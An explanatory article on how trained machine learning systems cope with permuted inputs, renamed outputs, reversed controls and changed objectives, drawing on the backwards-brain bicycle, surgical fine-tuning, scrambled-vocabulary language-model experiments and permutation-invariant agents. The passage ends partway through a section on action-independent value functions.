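# How trained machine learning systems adapt to changed objectives, remapped inputs and outputs, and unfamiliar instructions

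## What can change, and how a trained system can follow the change

As machine learning systems acquire abilities from data, they also learn conventions, which are fixed meanings for their inputs and outputs, such as which label stands for "positive" or which button moves left. Both the conventions and the goal can change after training. Someone might renumber the categories, reverse the wiring of a robot's motors, or ask a poker program to lose on purpose. Researchers study how systems respond to such changes under several names, including transfer, distribution shift and continual learning (learning a changing task without starting again from scratch). Adapting to a change can take anywhere from almost no new learning to nearly as much as learning from the beginning, and how easily a person can describe the change is a poor predictor of how much it will take.

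The best-known illustration involves a human learner, the engineer Destin Sandlin. In 2015 he published a video about a bicycle with gears in its head tube that made the front wheel turn right when he turned the handlebars left. He needed eight months to learn to ride it. By then he could no longer ride an ordinary bicycle, and he needed about twenty minutes to relearn, according to Hackaday's *Try Not To Fall Off The Backwards Brain Bike*.

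Sandlin qualified the eight months in the video's description on his channel, Smarter Every Day. He wrote that he only rode to the end of the driveway and back each day, without trying to force the learning, and that many people who stayed on such a bicycle had mastered it in much less than a day. One viewer, in HN Theater's *Hacker News Comments on The Backwards Brain Bicycle*, quotes him as practising "about 5 minutes every day", which would come to about twenty hours. Sandlin's six-year-old son took two weeks. Halliday, in *Discover The Backwards Brain Bicycle*, attributes this to the greater plasticity of children's brains, but the boy also had only three years of ordinary riding to overcome, and we can't separate the two effects from one anecdote.

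In a controlled experiment, *Initial development of skill with a reversed bicycle and a case series* (Magnard, Macaulay and colleagues, 2024), twenty graduate students had the reversed steering explained and demonstrated to them, then practised for eight ten-minute sessions. Nobody could ride by the end of the first day. Ten eventually rode the full 20-metre test course, and the group's average distance rose from 1.5 to 14.2 metres. Progress was S-shaped, with days of little change followed by rapid improvement. Knowing the rule was clearly not enough to ride the bicycle, but because all twenty students had heard it, the study cannot show whether it helped a little.

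People can sometimes adapt to a reversal quickly. *Distinct learning, retention, and generalization patterns in de novo learning* reports that when experiments mirrored people's reaching movements left to right, they compensated fully within 90 trials. In an online version, people who first explored how the cursor moved succeeded almost immediately. *De novo learning versus adaptation of continuous control* distinguishes adjusting an existing controller, building a new one, and "re-aiming", which means keeping the old controller and giving it a false target. Re-aiming may explain the fast results. It takes thought and time, which someone reaching for a dot on a screen has but a toppling cyclist does not. Neither experiment tested this explanation on bicycles.

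### Weights, policies and prompts

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes them through a simple non-linear function to the next layer. Training consists of choosing the weights. The designer defines a loss L, a single number that is high when the network's answers are bad, and an algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

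w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights, ∇L(w) for the slope of the loss with respect to each of them, and η for a small step size. The rule is local, meaning that each step makes only a small adjustment based on the slope at the current weights. It cannot exchange two rows of weights or reverse the sign of every weight in one step, even where that would solve the problem.

Fine-tuning continues gradient descent on new data, starting from a trained network. The network therefore brings a prior to the new task, meaning the tendency it has from earlier training before any training on that task. People usually fine-tune a network because this prior helps, but when the new task reverses the old one, the prior favors the wrong outputs.

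In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers. It repeatedly receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, and training makes actions that led to high reward more probable. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, usually written π(a | o), the probability of action a given observation o.

Large language models, which produce text by predicting what comes next, can adapt in a second way, through the prompt. This is the text a user supplies, and it may contain instructions, worked examples or feedback on earlier attempts. When examples or feedback in the prompt change the model's behaviour, researchers call this in-context learning. The model's weights do not change, and the effect ends when the prompt is removed.

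### Four kinds of change

It helps to write a trained system as three functions in a row:

y = D(C(E(x)))

The encoder E turns a raw input x into an internal description, the core C computes what to do about it, and the decoder D turns the result into an output y, such as a label, a word or a motor command. The objective is what the system is trained or told to achieve, and it is separate from these three functions.

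A change of inputs scrambles x before it reaches the system. If p is the scrambling, an encoder that first undoes p restores the old performance, and the core and decoder can stay as they are. A change of outputs alters what y does in the world, and a new decoder is enough to correct for it. The reversed bicycle is an example of this second kind. A rider's steering depends on lean and speed in a complicated, non-linear way, but the reversed bicycle leaves that relationship intact and only requires the rider to reverse the sign of the final steering command. A second reversing gear could quickly be fitted to do this instead. Both changes are remappings because they alter a convention and leave the underlying task the same.

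A change of objective is different, because the old computation may no longer be useful. A chess program that must now lose can reuse its knowledge of how the pieces move and perhaps its judgement of positions, but simply swapping the labels on a winning strategy does not produce a good losing one, because the program still has to get its opponent to win. The last kind of change is an instruction, which arrives as words in the input and can announce any of the other changes ("from now on, answer 'negative' when you mean 'positive'"). The system then has to follow it immediately, using its existing weights.

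Real networks have no marked boundaries between E, C and D, but there is some evidence that the division describes something real. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022) tested nine shifts in real image data, retraining one block of the network at a time with the rest frozen. Retraining the first block worked best when the change affected the input images, and retraining the last layer worked best when it affected the outputs. Retraining one well-chosen block could beat retraining the whole network. These were image classifiers, and the result may not carry over to every architecture, but it suggests that the repair for a given change belongs in a particular part of the network.

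Reinforcement learning researchers also include changes in how the environment responds to actions. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that these changes and changes of reward had received most of the field's attention, while changes to observations and action sets remained underexplored. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) warns against treating the kinds of change as interchangeable. Keeping a growing record of past experience in the context may be adequate when rewards drift slowly but harmful when actions are abruptly remapped, because most of the record then describes the old mapping.

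*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) draws another distinction, which applies to all four kinds of change. In virtual drift, the observations change but the best action for any given observation does not, while in real drift the same observation now calls for a different action. In the paper's example, a robot earns 10 points for touching a certain object. Showing the robot a new object that it should leave alone is virtual drift, and punishing it for touching the old one is real drift. A reversal, in which the right and wrong answers swap, is always real drift, and a system trained on the old answers will then be confidently wrong where an untrained system would only guess. Permuting the pixels of an image is closer to virtual drift because a scrambled digit resembles no digit the network has seen, so a single network could in principle learn to read both normal and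 scrambled digits.

### How to measure adaptation

Let P₀ be a system's performance just before a change, and P(n) its performance on the changed task after n further examples, steps or trials.

The immediate drop is P₀ − P(0). It was large in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (Tang and Ha, 2021), which cites the backwards bicycle as a motivation. Tang and Ha trained a small network to swing a pole upright on a moving cart, using five sensor readings. When they shuffled the order of the readings, the network's average score fell from 593 to 38, even though the pole, the cart and the information reaching the network had not changed.

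Recovery can be measured as the smallest n at which P(n) returns to an agreed share of P₀, such as 90%. *Design Principles for Lifelong Learning AI Accelerators* (2023) calls this performance recovery and measures it in time. The unit matters because Sandlin's recovery took eight months of calendar time but twenty hours of practice.

Another measure is the final level, the value at which P(n) settles. P₀ is one standard of comparison. A stricter one is a fresh system trained only on the changed task, the "single-task expert" of *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023), because a system can recover quickly and still settle below the level a fresh one would reach.

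Forgetting is the loss of performance on the old task while the system learns the new one. When the loss is severe, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. Many papers report the same quantity with the opposite sign, as backward transfer, which *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (2025) defines as the influence of learning a new task on the performance of past ones. Forward transfer is the benefit that old experience brings to a new task, compared with an agent that has no experience. After a reversal, forward transfer can be negative, meaning that the experienced agent does worse than the inexperienced one. The experiment above does not show whether this is true of the bicycle, because all of its participants could already ride.

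Forgetting on the bicycle is better documented, and riders can temporarily lose the old skill before they gain the new one. In the experiment by Magnard and colleagues, five of the twenty students never reached the phase of rapid improvement, but four of those five still got worse on the normal bicycle, needing between 3 and 13 more attempts to ride 20 metres on the ninth day than on the fifth. In the preprint *Learning a reversed bicycle disrupts predictive control and induces interference*, Nietschmann and Franklin likewise found that even short exposure to reversed steering disturbed normal riding. Long practice did not remove the effect entirely. Four riders with at least twelve hours on the reversed bicycle could switch between the two without a failed attempt, but they wobbled more on the normal one than the novices had at the start.

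The last measure is savings, which is how much faster a system relearns something that it learned before and then overwrote. If the first learning took n₁ trials and the relearning n₂, savings are 1 − n₂/n₁, so 0 means no advantage and values near 1 mean that the skill came back almost at once. Sandlin's twenty minutes are an example. Large savings suggest that the old skill was not lost. ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don’t Know Know-How* argues that his riding was suppressed rather than lost, and Magnard and colleagues take the same view of their students, who could ride normally again after a handful of trials. The same test works on networks, because the weights may still hold something about the old task even when the network scores poorly on it.

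### The size of a change in bits

The resources a system needs to recover from a change are hard to interpret without knowing roughly how big the change was. One way to measure its size is by the length of the message needed to specify it. If the receiver already knows what sort of change to expect, and there are N equally likely possibilities, the message needs log₂ N bits. For a permutation of k items, N is k! (k factorial, the number of ways to order them), which grows quickly with k.

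| Change | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels swapped or not; steering reversed or not | 2 | 1 |
| Five sensor readings in a new order | 5! = 120 | about 7 |
| Ten class labels permuted | 10! = 3,628,800 | about 22 |
| 784 pixels permuted | 784! | about 6,400 |

The last row uses the 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits on which researchers have tested networks for decades. Even there, a message specifying a random permutation of the 784 pixels takes only about 800 bytes, the length of a paragraph of plain text. Some permutations can be described in one short sentence, such as "Read the pixels in reverse order."

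These figures leave out the amount of evidence needed to discover the change, but for labels that amount is also small. Take a classifier that sorts images into ten equally common classes without error, and permute the names of the classes. A learner given that only the names have changed can record each class's new name as it appears. It needs to see only nine of the ten classes, because the last name follows by elimination. If examples arrive at random, this takes about 19 examples on average. For two swapped labels, a single example is enough.

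The repair inside the network is also simple to describe. Reordering the ten rows of weights in the last layer corrects for permuted labels, and reordering the columns in the first layer corrects for permuted pixels. Either edit restores the old performance exactly, without training. Gradient descent has to reach an equivalent set of weights by small steps, starting from weights that fit the old convention. The students on the bicycle knew the one bit that described the change before they mounted, but they still needed days of practice, when they succeeded at all. Why does a change that can be described so briefly take so much training to learn?

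## Changed inputs: permuted pixels, scrambled vocabularies and reordered sensors

When a change scrambles a network's inputs, an exact repair often exists, and it takes one line of algebra. Consider a network with two layers:

y = v · φ(Bx)

Here x is the list of input numbers, the matrix B holds the first layer's weights, and v holds the last layer's weights. The function φ acts on each hidden unit separately. In this section φ is the rectifier (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

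Suppose the inputs now arrive as Ax instead of x, where A is an invertible matrix, meaning that another matrix A⁻¹ undoes it. A might permute the inputs, reverse their signs or mix them together. If we replace B by BA⁻¹, the network computes

v · φ(BA⁻¹Ax) = v · φ(Bx)

which is the old output for every input. When A is a permutation, BA⁻¹ is simply B with its columns reordered.

Retraining only the last layer may not achieve this. For example, a network with two inputs, one hidden unit, B = (1, −1) and v = 1 outputs φ(x₁ − x₂), which is x₁ − x₂ when that is positive and zero otherwise. For the readings (3, 1), the output is 2. If the two wires are swapped, the same readings arrive as (1, 3). The hidden unit then computes φ(1 − 3) = 0, so the output is zero whatever v is. Swapping the columns of B gives (−1, 1), and the hidden unit computes φ(−1 + 3) = 2 again.

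Changing only the last layer would have been enough if a second hidden unit had computed φ(x₂ − x₁), because v could then have switched to that unit. Whether this works therefore depends on what the old hidden units preserve, and a wide network usually preserves more than a narrow one.

Gradient descent can fail to find the repair even when it can change both layers. If the one-unit network is trained on two swapped examples, (1, 3) with the correct answer 2 and (3, 1) with the correct answer 0, it ends up giving 0 for both. On the first example the hidden unit is off, so small changes to the weights don't affect the output and the slope is zero. On the second the network initially gives 2, so training adjusts the weights until it gives 0, and then learning stops. Larger networks rarely get stuck this completely, because some of their units are on for almost any input, but the exact repair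 can still be far from the starting weights.

The algebra also assumes that every input has its own weights. Many image classifiers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filter at every position. Such a filter can compensate for a change of colour balance, but it can't undo a random permutation of the pixels. Experiments with long sequences of pixel permutations usually use fully connected networks, to which the algebra does apply.

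### Which layers to retrain

*Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* proves two propositions about this two-layer network. The first is that after an invertible change of inputs, some choice of B always restores the old performance, but changing only v may not. The paper's example of v failing is A = −I, which reverses the sign of every input. If every hidden unit was on before the change, every one is off after it, so the output is zero for any v.

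The second proposition covers changes of output in which the correct answer is multiplied by t. Replacing v by tv always works, but changing B instead may not. If t = −1 and all the weights in v are positive, no choice of B can produce the negative answers now required, because hidden units after a rectifier are never negative.

Both propositions are about which weights exist, not which ones training will find. The paper's main theorem addresses training when new data are scarce. In the simplest case, the network has one hidden unit and no rectifier, so y = v(b · x), where b is a single row of weights. Half of the new inputs resemble the old ones, and half point in directions absent from the original training data. The new examples are too few to cover all of the old directions, and gradient descent does not change b in the directions left uncovered.

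If full fine-tuning changes v, the network's answers also change in the uncovered directions, where they were already right. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps v² − |b|² constant, so if v ends up unchanged, b keeps its original length and can't fit the new directions except by coincidence. Barring that coincidence, full fine-tuning always leaves some error. Freezing v, which was already correct, removes the constraint on b, and training b alone then reaches zero error with high probability, given enough examples of the new directions.

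The experiments used real images and much larger networks, fine-tuned on small labelled samples from the changed task. The table gives accuracy, in percent, after retraining every layer and after retraining only the best block, chosen on held-out data.

| Change | No retraining | All layers | Best block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs (input) | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 |
| Corrupted ImageNet photographs (input) | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 |
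| New subtypes of familiar classes, Entity-30 (features) | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 |
| Hair colour no longer linked to gender, CelebA (output) | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 |
| Ten labels renumbered from y to 9 − y (output) | 0 | 85.9 | 93.8 |

Fine-tuning only the best block, which was the first for corrupted photographs and the last for output changes, beat full fine-tuning by 0.9 to 7.9 points. The margin is largest for the renumbered labels, the only pure remapping in the table. Blur and noise also destroy information, so no retraining could fully restore accuracy.

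In a more controlled test, the experimenters added noise to the weights of one block of the network instead of altering the images, then retrained each block in turn. With noise in the first block, retraining that block brought accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 33.7% for retraining only the last layer and 87.8% for retraining the whole network. With noise in the last layer, retraining the first block reached only 37.4%. Retraining the third block, however, worked as well as retraining the last layer itself (92.0% and 91.8%), so a neighbouring block can sometimes compensate for the damaged one.

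Choosing the right block matters more when the new images have no labels. One method adjusts the network so that it gives confident, consistent predictions for altered copies of each image. When these adjustments accumulated over a stream of corrupted ImageNet images, accuracy fell from 46.5% to 1.8% if all layers could change, but rose to 49.0% if only the first block could. With labels, the advantage of tuning only the first block rather than the whole network shrank on corrupted CIFAR-10 images as the amount of data grew.

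In practice, someone first has to work out which block to retrain. The surgical fine-tuning paper's best automatic method gives larger learning rates to layers whose gradients are large relative to their weights. It came close to the best block on corrupted CIFAR-10 images (81.4%) but fell well short on renumbered labels (87.7%). *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with such diagnostics. An earlier version claimed that gradients on misclassified images identified which layers to repair. A test of all 35 ways of choosing three of the network's seven layer groups then showed that layers with large gradients were good but not optimal targets, and that retraining those with small gradients made the classifier worse. This objection applies less to the surgical fine-tuning results, because they compare every block individually.

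Retraining only a few layers can also fail when the inputs change. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) studied networks that approximate the solutions of physical equations, and changed the geometry of the problem. Retraining only the output layer and the normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network, did no better than starting from scratch, while full fine-tuning did better. This suggests that the new geometry did more than alter the scale of features the network already computed, since retraining those layers should have been enough to correct that. In robotics, *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) adapts models to changes such as tinted camera images, clutter and reworded instructions by training small add-on modules only in the regions of the network that a diagnostic selects.

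### Scrambled vocabularies

Renaming the words of a language also permutes a model's inputs. A language model processes text as numbered tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its first layer, the embedding matrix, has one row of weights for each token. If someone renumbers the tokens, reordering the rows to match restores the model exactly.

Specifying a scrambled vocabulary takes a much longer message than specifying permuted pixels. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it takes log₂(50,000!) bits, or about 700,000 (roughly 90 kilobytes), so we should expect some difficulty. But even a modest collection of text contains far more than 700,000 bits of evidence about which token is which.

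In *Oolong*, Wu, Tamkin and Papadimitriou (2022) compared renaming words with reordering them. They started from models pretrained on normal text and altered English in one respect at a time. In some versions they reversed the words of each sentence, shuffled them at random, or rearranged phrases to follow French or Japanese order. In others they left the sentences alone and either swapped rows of the embedding matrix or replaced the matrix with random numbers. They then fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks. In a second condition, before fine-tuning, they continued pretraining the models to fill in missing words on 15 million tokens of the altered English.

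The table gives scores on four of the tasks, before and after the arrow for models without and with continued pretraining.

| Task | Normal English | Reversed order | Random order | Swapped tokens | New embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | .88 → .88 | .85 → .86 | .82 → .82 | .34 → .72 | .53 → .73 |
| How similar are two sentences? (STS-B) | .89 → .89 | .87 → .87 | .87 → .88 | .06 → .76 | .06 → .77 |
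| Is the review positive? (SST-2) | .94 → .94 | .91 → .93 | .86 → .88 | .79 → .83 | .79 → .85 |
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | .58 → .59 | .01 → .35 | .04 → .22 | .00 → .05 | .00 → .06 |

On most tasks, changing the word order lowered the models' performance only a little, while changing the embeddings lowered it a great deal. Continued pretraining on 15 million tokens, which the paper puts at about 0.45% of the original pretraining data, raised the similarity score from .06 to .77 but left a clear gap on every task in the table. Wu and her co-authors conclude that models cannot recover from misaligned vocabulary even with continued pretraining, which is too strong given the rise in the similarity score.

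The results for word order may also overstate how well the models adapted. The models still scored .82 on the first task after random shuffling, which removes the order completely, so that task evidently depends little on word order. On grammaticality, where order matters most, reversing the sentences lowered the score from .58 to .01, and continued pretraining recovered only a little over half of the loss, even though reversal is a simple rule to describe.

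The last two columns are directly relevant to the BA⁻¹ repair. Swapping tokens left all the right rows in the embedding matrix, so the model only had to match each row with its new token. Using new embeddings removed those rows. After continued pretraining, the two conditions still scored within 0.02 of each other on all four tasks. Having the correct rows elsewhere in the matrix apparently made almost no difference to gradient descent.

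Earlier experiments on scrambled English had been more encouraging. In *Identifying the Limits of Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer for Pretrained Models*, Wu, Liu and Potts (2021) consistently replaced each word in a dataset with a different one, so "history" in a film review might always become "dark". They fine-tuned and tested BERT, a pretrained language model, on the scrambled text. With random substitutions, its accuracy on SNLI, which also involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, fell only from .91 to .82. An LSTM, an older kind of network, scored .78 on the same task in normal English.

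BERT might have relearned the language from the fine-tuning data, which had 550,000 examples for this task. To check, Wu, Liu and Potts trained BERT networks of various depths from random starting weights. Pretrained networks did consistently better on scrambled classification tasks, so some benefit of pretraining survived the renaming. Pretraining made little difference on tasks that require a label for every word, such as its part of speech or whether it belongs to a name. Accuracy at finding names fell from .95 to .72. These tasks presumably depend more on knowing individual words.

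Both sets of experiments included QNLI, the task of deciding whether a passage answers a question, but the scores after scrambling differ widely. BERT reached .79 with random substitutions in 2021, while the models in *Oolong* reached .60 with swapped tokens and no continued pretraining. The models, the substitutions and the training all differed. In 2021 the experimenters tried seven learning rates, the largest twenty times the highest in *Oolong*, and trained until the scores stopped improving. *Oolong* used two low rates and three passes through the data for most tasks. Low learning rates help when the new task resembles the old one because they preserve what a network has learned, but they hinder training when a whole layer has to change. The training settings may therefore account for part of the failure in *Oolong*.

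### Two copies of English

These experiments renamed the words after pretraining. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, instead trained models from scratch on two versions of English at once, to find out whether a fact learned in one would be available in the other. The two versions had the same grammar, words and division into tokens. In the permuted condition, both versions used the same set of token numbers but assigned them differently, so a number that meant "river" in the first might mean "seven" in the second. In another condition, the second version had a separate set of numbers.

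To trace what the models learned, the researchers inserted 2,048 invented facts into the training text, such as what a fictional company sells. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each copy of English, in every combination. Afterwards the models answered multiple-choice questions about the facts. For questions in copy A, the researchers fitted the equation

accuracy = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B + ε

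where N_A and N_B count how often a fact appeared in each copy, α is a constant and ε is the remaining error. The coefficient β_A is the accuracy gained from one appearance in the language of the question, and β_B is the gain from one appearance in the other language. Their score is

CL_eq = 100 × β_B / β_A

averaged over both directions. A score of 100% means that reading a fact in the other copy is as useful as reading it in the same one, and 0% means that it is useless.

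With permuted tokens the score was −2.6%, which the researchers treat as zero because noise produces small negative values. The score was also −2.6% with separate token numbers. A model about twenty times larger, which they tested only with separate token numbers, scored −1.5%. The measure can detect sharing, since the score was 99.0% when the researchers forced corresponding tokens in the two copies to share 99.9% of their embedding.

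If networks learned to undo a renaming on their own, the scores should have been close to 100%. With separate token numbers, the embeddings of corresponding tokens had almost no similarity (0.012 on a scale where 1 means identical). After the researchers fitted a single linear map from one copy to the other, similarity rose to 0.560 on tokens left out of the fitting. The model had learned much the same structure twice, and a matrix much like A⁻¹ would have connected the two copies, but training did not produce it.

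A likely reason is that training did not require the connection. The model could predict each copy from its own text, and gradient descent did not reward storing a fact once instead of twice. The other conditions fit this explanation. Letting the two copies share just the 2% most frequent tokens raised the score to 59.9%, and mixing words from both in 60% of the documents raised it to 71.8%. Giving corresponding tokens identical embeddings at the start produced a score of 78.6%, and the embeddings then drifted apart somewhat during training.

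Each condition was a single training run, and the equation fits a straight line to learning that levels off. Fitting a curve instead changes the 78.6% to 45.1%, so the intermediate scores are uncertain, but the separate-token result stays near zero under both fits. The experiment measures only knowledge of facts, so it is compatible with BERT's success on scrambled text in 2021. There, the pretrained network's general ability to compare sentences may have carried over once fine-tuning had repaired the embeddings.

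Gaber and colleagues undid part of the renaming between real languages by replacing each Arabic word in the training text with an English equivalent from a dictionary, keeping the Arabic grammar and word order. The score for sharing between Arabic and English rose from 0.9% to 12.6%, though the same text took about 30% more tokens. With a shuffled dictionary, the score reached only 3.0%, so the benefit came mainly from matching meanings, not from the shared alphabet or vocabulary.

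### Agents that ignore the order of their sensors

A designer who expects the inputs to change order can also build a network for which the order makes no difference. Tang and Ha built such networks for the pole task described earlier and for three others. Training an ordinary network on shuffled inputs might teach it every arrangement of the pole task's five sensors, but Tang and Ha's simulated four-legged robot has 28 sensors, which can be ordered in about 3 × 10²⁹ ways.

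Their solution gives every sensor its own small module, and all the modules have identical weights. Each module receives only its own sensor's reading and the agent's previous action, and produces two lists of numbers, a key k and a value v. An attention mechanism then combines them. It holds a fixed set of lists called queries, and for each query q_i it computes a weighted sum over all the sensors:

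m_i = Σ_b σ(q_i · k_b) v_b

The index b runs over the sensors, and σ is a function that turns the match between a query and a key into a weight. Rewiring the sensors reorders the terms of the sum, which doesn't change its value. The rest of the network receives only the numbers m_i, so its input stays the same.

The modules still have to work out what each sensor measures, because joint angles and joint speeds must be processed differently. In the pole and robot tasks, they use a memory of recent readings to do this. The previous action also helps, because many of the robot's joints produce similar signals, and how a reading responds to the agent's movements indicates which joint it comes from.

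The agent scored about 471 with the pole's sensors in any order, while the ordinary network scored 593 with them in the normal order and 38 with them shuffled. With the four-legged robot, the agent scored 2,576 with shuffled sensors, while an ordinary network scored 2,700 in the normal order and 232 after shuffling. In the video game Pong, the agent got a perfect score of 21 with the screen cut into small squares and rearranged.

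This tolerance reduces performance even when the sensors are in their original order, by about 20% in the pole task, because the agent spends the start of each episode identifying them. It also requires more computation, since the attention mechanism has to process every piece of the screen separately. The method failed when the pieces were single pixels. It works with squares of six by six pixels, which keep local detail intact, so it does not solve the pixel permutations discussed above.

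This is invariance by design rather than adaptation, because the agent's weights don't change after the shuffle and it receives no reward or error signal that would reveal the new order. The first moments of an episode involve something closer to adaptation, as each module uses recent readings to identify its sensor. Tang and Ha tested this by reshuffling the sensors during an episode, which leaves each module with a memory of the wrong sensor. The pole score fell from 472 to 407 when they reshuffled every 500 steps, and to 107 when they reshuffled every 25. The robot's performance held up much better, with a score of 2,053 even when they reshuffled every 25 steps.

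The guarantee also covers only the change that the designers anticipated. Reordering the sensors does not affect the sum, but reversing a sensor's sign changes its keys and values, and nothing in the architecture cancels that out. The method does not extend to the agent's actions, whose order has to stay fixed. Tang and Ha point out that an agent with rearranged actions would need feedback from the environment, including rewards, to learn what each action now does.

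## Changed outputs: renamed classes and reversed controls

The exact repair for renamed classes, which is to reorder the rows of weights in the last layer, is easy to check. The last layer takes a list of features h from the layer below and computes one number, called a logit, for each class:

z = Vh + u

The matrix V has one row of weights per class, and u holds one constant per class. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If P is the permutation matrix that turns the old order of names into the new one, replacing V with PV and u with Pu reorders the logits, and therefore the probabilities, in the same way.

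This works whatever the earlier layers compute, which helps explain why retraining the last layer worked best for renumbered labels in the surgical fine-tuning experiments. But gradient descent lowers the old name's logit and raises the new name's logit gradually, and the time this takes depends on how confident the network was.

### Unlearning a confident answer

Consider a classifier with two classes and a single adjustable number, the logit z, which is the logarithm of the odds in favour of the old label. The probability of the old label is

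p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. After the labels are swapped, the correct label has probability 1 − p, so the loss is −log(1 − p) and its slope with respect to z is p. Each step of gradient descent therefore lowers z by ηp, where η is the learning rate. While the classifier is confidently wrong, p is close to 1 and z falls by almost η per step.

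Let t be the learning rate times the number of steps. For small steps,

dz/dt = −p = −1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and the time needed to go from an initial logit c down to 0, where the odds are even, is

T = ∫₀ᶜ (1 + e^(−z)) dz = c + 1 − e^(−c)

When c = 4, confidence in the old label is 98.2% and T is about 5, or about 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. When c = 8, confidence is 99.97% and T is about 9, or about 90 steps at the same rate. The odds in favour of the wrong answer are 55 times higher in the second case, but unlearning it takes less than twice as long.

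This depends on the loss. If the classifier minimised the squared error p² instead, the slope would be 2p²(1 − p), which is nearly zero when p is close to 1. The same calculation gives a time of about 35 for c = 4 and about 1,500 for c = 8. Cross-entropy avoids this problem because its gradient is largest when the classifier is confident and wrong.

Reaching even odds also takes only a small part of the training time. To become as confident in the new label as it was in the old one, the classifier must continue from 0 to −c, which takes a further c + e^c − 1. For c = 4 this is about 58, so the complete reversal takes about 63. A classifier starting from even odds would take 58, so in this simple model, having learned the opposite answer adds less than a tenth to the training time.

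Real networks adjust weights, which can make the reversal faster or slower. If only the last layer is trained, a step on one image also shifts the logits of other images with similar features, which speeds up the reversal. Training two layers together can slow it down. Suppose z = vb, where v and b are positive weights in successive layers. After the swap, gradient descent lowers v at a rate proportional to b, and b at a rate proportional to v. If they start out equal, they shrink towards zero together, and the logit never becomes negative. If v starts out larger, b crosses zero first and changes sign, and learning continues. Large networks are unlikely to have weights this exactly balanced, but freezing one of the two layers removes the obstacle.

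All these figures are for a single swap that the network learns by changing its weights. Repeated swaps, and swapped labels in a language model's prompt, raise different problems.

### Corrections in the wrong direction

A classifier in training receives the correct answer after each mistake. Someone reaching for a target sees only how far the hand missed, and must already know how changing the movement would change the result. Suppose an action a produces the outcome

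y = wa + b

where w and b describe the arm and the display. The error e is the outcome minus the target. A learner who remembers that w is positive can correct each attempt by subtracting ηe from the action. The next error is then (1 − ηw)e. With w = 1, the error shrinks by the factor 1 − η on every trial. After a mirror reversal w is −1, and the same correction multiplies the error by 1 + η.

For example, let η = 0.2, and let the hand start 10 mm to the right of the target. Over three trials the error falls to 8, 6.4 and 5.1 mm. The experimenter then mirrors the display around the target, so that a hand 5.1 mm to the right appears 5.1 mm to the left. The learner moves further right to compensate, and over the next four trials the error grows to 6.1, 7.4, 8.8 and 10.6 mm, exceeding the initial 10 mm.

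Changes that preserve the sign do much less harm. If w doubles, the error still shrinks, to 0.6 times its previous size on each trial. If the experimenter rotates a two-dimensional display by an angle θ, each trial multiplies the length of the error by √(1 − 2η cos θ + η²), which is below 1 whenever cos θ is greater than η/2. With η = 0.2, the old corrections still reduce the error for rotations of up to about 84 degrees.

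Finding the new sign of w takes little data. Without noise, two different actions and their outcomes are enough to calculate w. But a learner that adjusts its estimate gradually has to move it from 1 through 0 to −1, and its corrections push the outcome the wrong way until the estimate passes zero.

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms do not necessarily learn this way. In *What deep reinforcement learning tells us about human motor learning and vice-versa*, Garibbo, Ludwig and colleagues (2022) tested three families of algorithm on a simulated mirror-reversed reaching task. People get worse immediately after such a reversal, but all three kinds of algorithm kept improving.

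Two of them, REINFORCE and DDPG, learn directly which actions earn more reward and don't use the hand's apparent position. Mirroring the display around the target moves the hand's image to the other side but keeps it the same distance from the target, so each action earns the same reward as before. The last, a model-based algorithm, learns to predict the outcome of each action and then searches for actions with better predicted outcomes. Its model still predicted the hand's true position, so its corrections went in the right direction. Its error kept falling even as the mirrored outcomes entered the model's training data.

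To reproduce the human pattern, Garibbo and colleagues wrote the effect of the policy's parameters φ on the reward r as a chain of three slopes:

dr/dφ = (dr/dy) × (dy/da) × (da/dφ)

The first slope gives the direction in which the hand should move, and the second gives the action that would move it there. The MB-DPG algorithm takes the first from the observed position of the hand and the second from a learned model. After the reversal, the first slope changes sign at once while the model still holds the old relationship, so the product of the two slopes points the wrong way. Performance gets worse until the model learns the inverted relationship, then recovers. MB-DPG also recovered faster from rotations than from mirror reversal, as people do.

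MB-DPG resembles people partly because the researchers tuned it to match human data. People's performance levels off after the initial decline, and the researchers reproduced this by greatly slowing the model's learning and limiting the influence of large errors. The model also does not represent deliberate re-aiming, which may explain people's quick success in the mirrored reaching experiments described earlier.

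The experiment also does not show that REINFORCE or DDPG would cope with reversed controls, because it changed what the agent saw of its hand but not the reward for each action. On the reversed bicycle, the rewards do change, because a turn of the handlebars that used to prevent a fall now causes one.

### Keeping the plan and replacing the actions

Much of what an agent learns, such as the best route through a maze, does not depend on which button does what. But common algorithms mix this knowledge with knowledge of the controls. Q-learning, for example, estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Each estimate is for a particular action, so changing what the actions do makes most of the estimates wrong.

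Edwards, Sahni and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Q(s, s') with Deep Deterministic Dynamics Gradients*, removed the actions from the estimates. Their value function scores the move from a state s to a neighbouring state s′:

Q(s, s′) = r(s, s′) + γ max Q(s′, s″)

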